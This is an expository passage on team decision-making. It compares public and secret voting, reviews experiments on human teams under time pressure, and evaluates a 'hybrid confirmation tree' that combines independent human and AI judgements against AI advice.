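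Public votes can help when members differ in ability, because a rule that counts every vote equally ignores those differences. A weak member who hears a strong member's vote can lean towards it, which in effect gives the strong member more weight. In one example, three members with a d′ of 2, 1 and 0.67 decided by majority. Public voting beat secret voting whatever the order, and worked best when the member of middling ability voted first. With four members and a rule that needed two "signal" votes, it was best for the second-best member to vote first. Under AND and OR, public votes still don't help, and the order makes no difference. A member's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote "signal" (under AND) or none of them do (under OR), so each member can assume this without seeing the votes.

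People do not seem to ignore earlier votes when they should. In *Team decision making with social learning*, Rhim and Goyal (2018) had people vote in turn on a task where the team would do best if everyone ignored the earlier votes. Those votes still influenced people almost as strongly as when the experimenters rewarded only individual correctness. Following earlier votes is sensible for someone who wants only to be right personally, and the participants apparently kept that habit even when the team had already counted the votes.

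The habit does modest harm. Suppose three members each have a d′ of 1, as before, and each later voter adjusts fully to the earlier votes, as someone trying to be right individually should. The majority is then wrong in 24.3% of cases instead of 22.7%, which loses about a fifth of the benefit of having three voters. In the thesis *Aggregation and influence in teams of imperfect decision makers*, Rhim concludes that ballots should be secret when voters have equally good information. Rhim also finds that a team voting secretly always does worse if its members have mistaken beliefs about how common signals are, whereas some mistaken beliefs helped the chains of decision-makers.

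Information that every voter sees can do more damage. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, gave committee members private information and also an expert opinion that was more accurate than any one member's. In theory the committee could have used both to decide better. In the laboratory, members gave the expert opinion too much weight when they voted, and the committees lost much of what their members knew individually, because members who copy the same expert add no independent opinions. An AI that shows its verdict to a whole panel before the vote creates the same risk.

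### Two human teams

The conditions so far assume that members can apply any threshold equally well. Boettcher and Tenney (1985), in *On the Analysis and Design of Human Information Processing Organizations*, tested what happens when they can't. Two people acted as a submarine and a surface ship searching for another submarine. The first judged whether a pattern on a screen lay to the left or right of a line and sent a "target" or "no target" message based on that judgment. The second compared their own reading with one of two lines, depending on the message, and gave the final answer.

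A new pattern reached the first person every 260 milliseconds, but a careful answer took about 330 milliseconds when the line was at its ideal position. To keep up, this person had to guess on almost half of the patterns. The second person had 240 milliseconds and made more errors when they had to switch between their two lines more often.

Boettcher and Tenney measured each person's speed and accuracy separately, then calculated the best thresholds for the team under these limits. They found that the first person's threshold should be set as low as allowed. That person would then answer "target" about 95% of the time, quickly and without guessing, and the second person would rarely have to switch.

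| Condition | Predicted error | Observed error in two tests |
|---|---|---|
| No time pressure, ideal thresholds | 6% | – |
| Time pressure, ideal thresholds kept | 21% | 20%, 20% |
| Time pressure, adjusted thresholds | 15% | 15%, 14% |

There were only two tests per condition, but Boettcher found similar results with other people. The close match is encouraging for designers because measurements of individuals predicted the pair's performance. In the calculated solution, however, the first member gives the same answer 95% of the time and so contributes very little. The calculation produced this solution because handling more informative messages would have made the second person less accurate.

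Mallubhatla, Pattipati and colleagues (1991), in *A model of distributed team information processing under ambiguity*, studied how a leader and two expert subordinates used noisy and sometimes ambiguous measurements to decide whether a contact was a threat or neutral. Compared with the best possible team, people changed their beliefs too little in response to evidence, a bias known as conservatism. The leader also gave the subordinates' reports too little weight. A model that included both biases matched the data very well.

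This leader resembles the people who shifted their cutoffs only about half as far as they should have after hearing from an aid. Rhim and Goyal's voters seem to have made the opposite mistake and given other people's verdicts too much weight. Both results could come from people giving another member's verdict a moderate weight whatever the structure of the team. That weight is too small in a hierarchy, where nobody else takes the verdict into account, and too large in a vote among equals, where the verdict already counts.

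### Independent votes instead of advice

If people handle other members' verdicts badly, a designer could hide those verdicts. *Beyond AI advice* tests this idea with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A human and an AI separately judge each case. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. This is a majority vote of three in which the third member votes only when their vote is decisive.

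The study used ten existing data sets, with over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. For each case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with the unaided answers of every pair of people, and compared the accuracy with that of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points.

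The difference arises when the human and the AI disagree, which happened in about a third of cases.

| | AI right, human wrong | AI wrong, human right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Advised human ends with the right answer | 34% | 80% |
| Tiebreaker gives the right answer | 71% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. The tiebreaker had no first answer to defend and sided with a correct AI twice as often as advised people did. The tiebreaker was also worse at rejecting a wrong AI, but those cases were less common. The 47% also shows that the votes were not conditionally independent, because people tended to err on the cases the AI got wrong.

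On these averages, the tiebreaker settled about 62% of disagreements correctly, compared with about 52% for advised humans. But the AI was also right in about 62% of the disagreements, so always siding with it would have done about as well overall as asking a second person. A second person is useful for ensuring that at least one person supports every decision, and in tasks where people are at least as good as the AI. In judging book reviews, for example, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%.

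The tree's performance also depends on how accurate the tiebreaker is. In the five data sets where the same people worked with and without advice, a tiebreaker from the most accurate third raised accuracy by 5.6 to 17 points compared with AI advice, and the least accurate first members gained most. With a tiebreaker from the least accurate third, the tree did worse than advice by 1 to 3.3 points. The study therefore suggests reserving senior experts for disputed cases. When the AI explained its answers, the tree still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all from a fake hotel review detection task in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

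A parallel vote can beat an advised human without contradicting the result that a tandem never does worse than a parallel vote, partly because that result compares teams with the same members. The tree needed a second human in 22% to 49% of cases. If every member has a d′ of 1, even a perfect tandem of a human and an AI is wrong in 25.8% of cases, while a majority of three is wrong in 22.7%. Some of the 4.45 points may therefore come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgements independent.

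But real advice-takers can also do worse than a parallel vote of the same two members. In Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments, answering "signal" whenever either the person or the aid did so would have given a higher d′ than participants achieved after seeing the aid's verdict. The theorem guarantees only what a tandem can achieve, and people may fall short of it. Someone who sticks to a first answer, or defers to the aid at the wrong times, is using a worse rule than a machine could have applied to the two votes.

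In the tree, an advised human matches the tiebreaker only if, after disagreeing with the AI, they can tell who is right as often as a fresh person could solve the case. Advised people did so less often, partly because they accepted too little advice. An experiment to measure how much independence itself contributes would need the same number of people in both arrangements and would show the second human the two conflicting verdicts in only some cases. In theory, seeing the verdicts cannot make that person's decisions less accurate.
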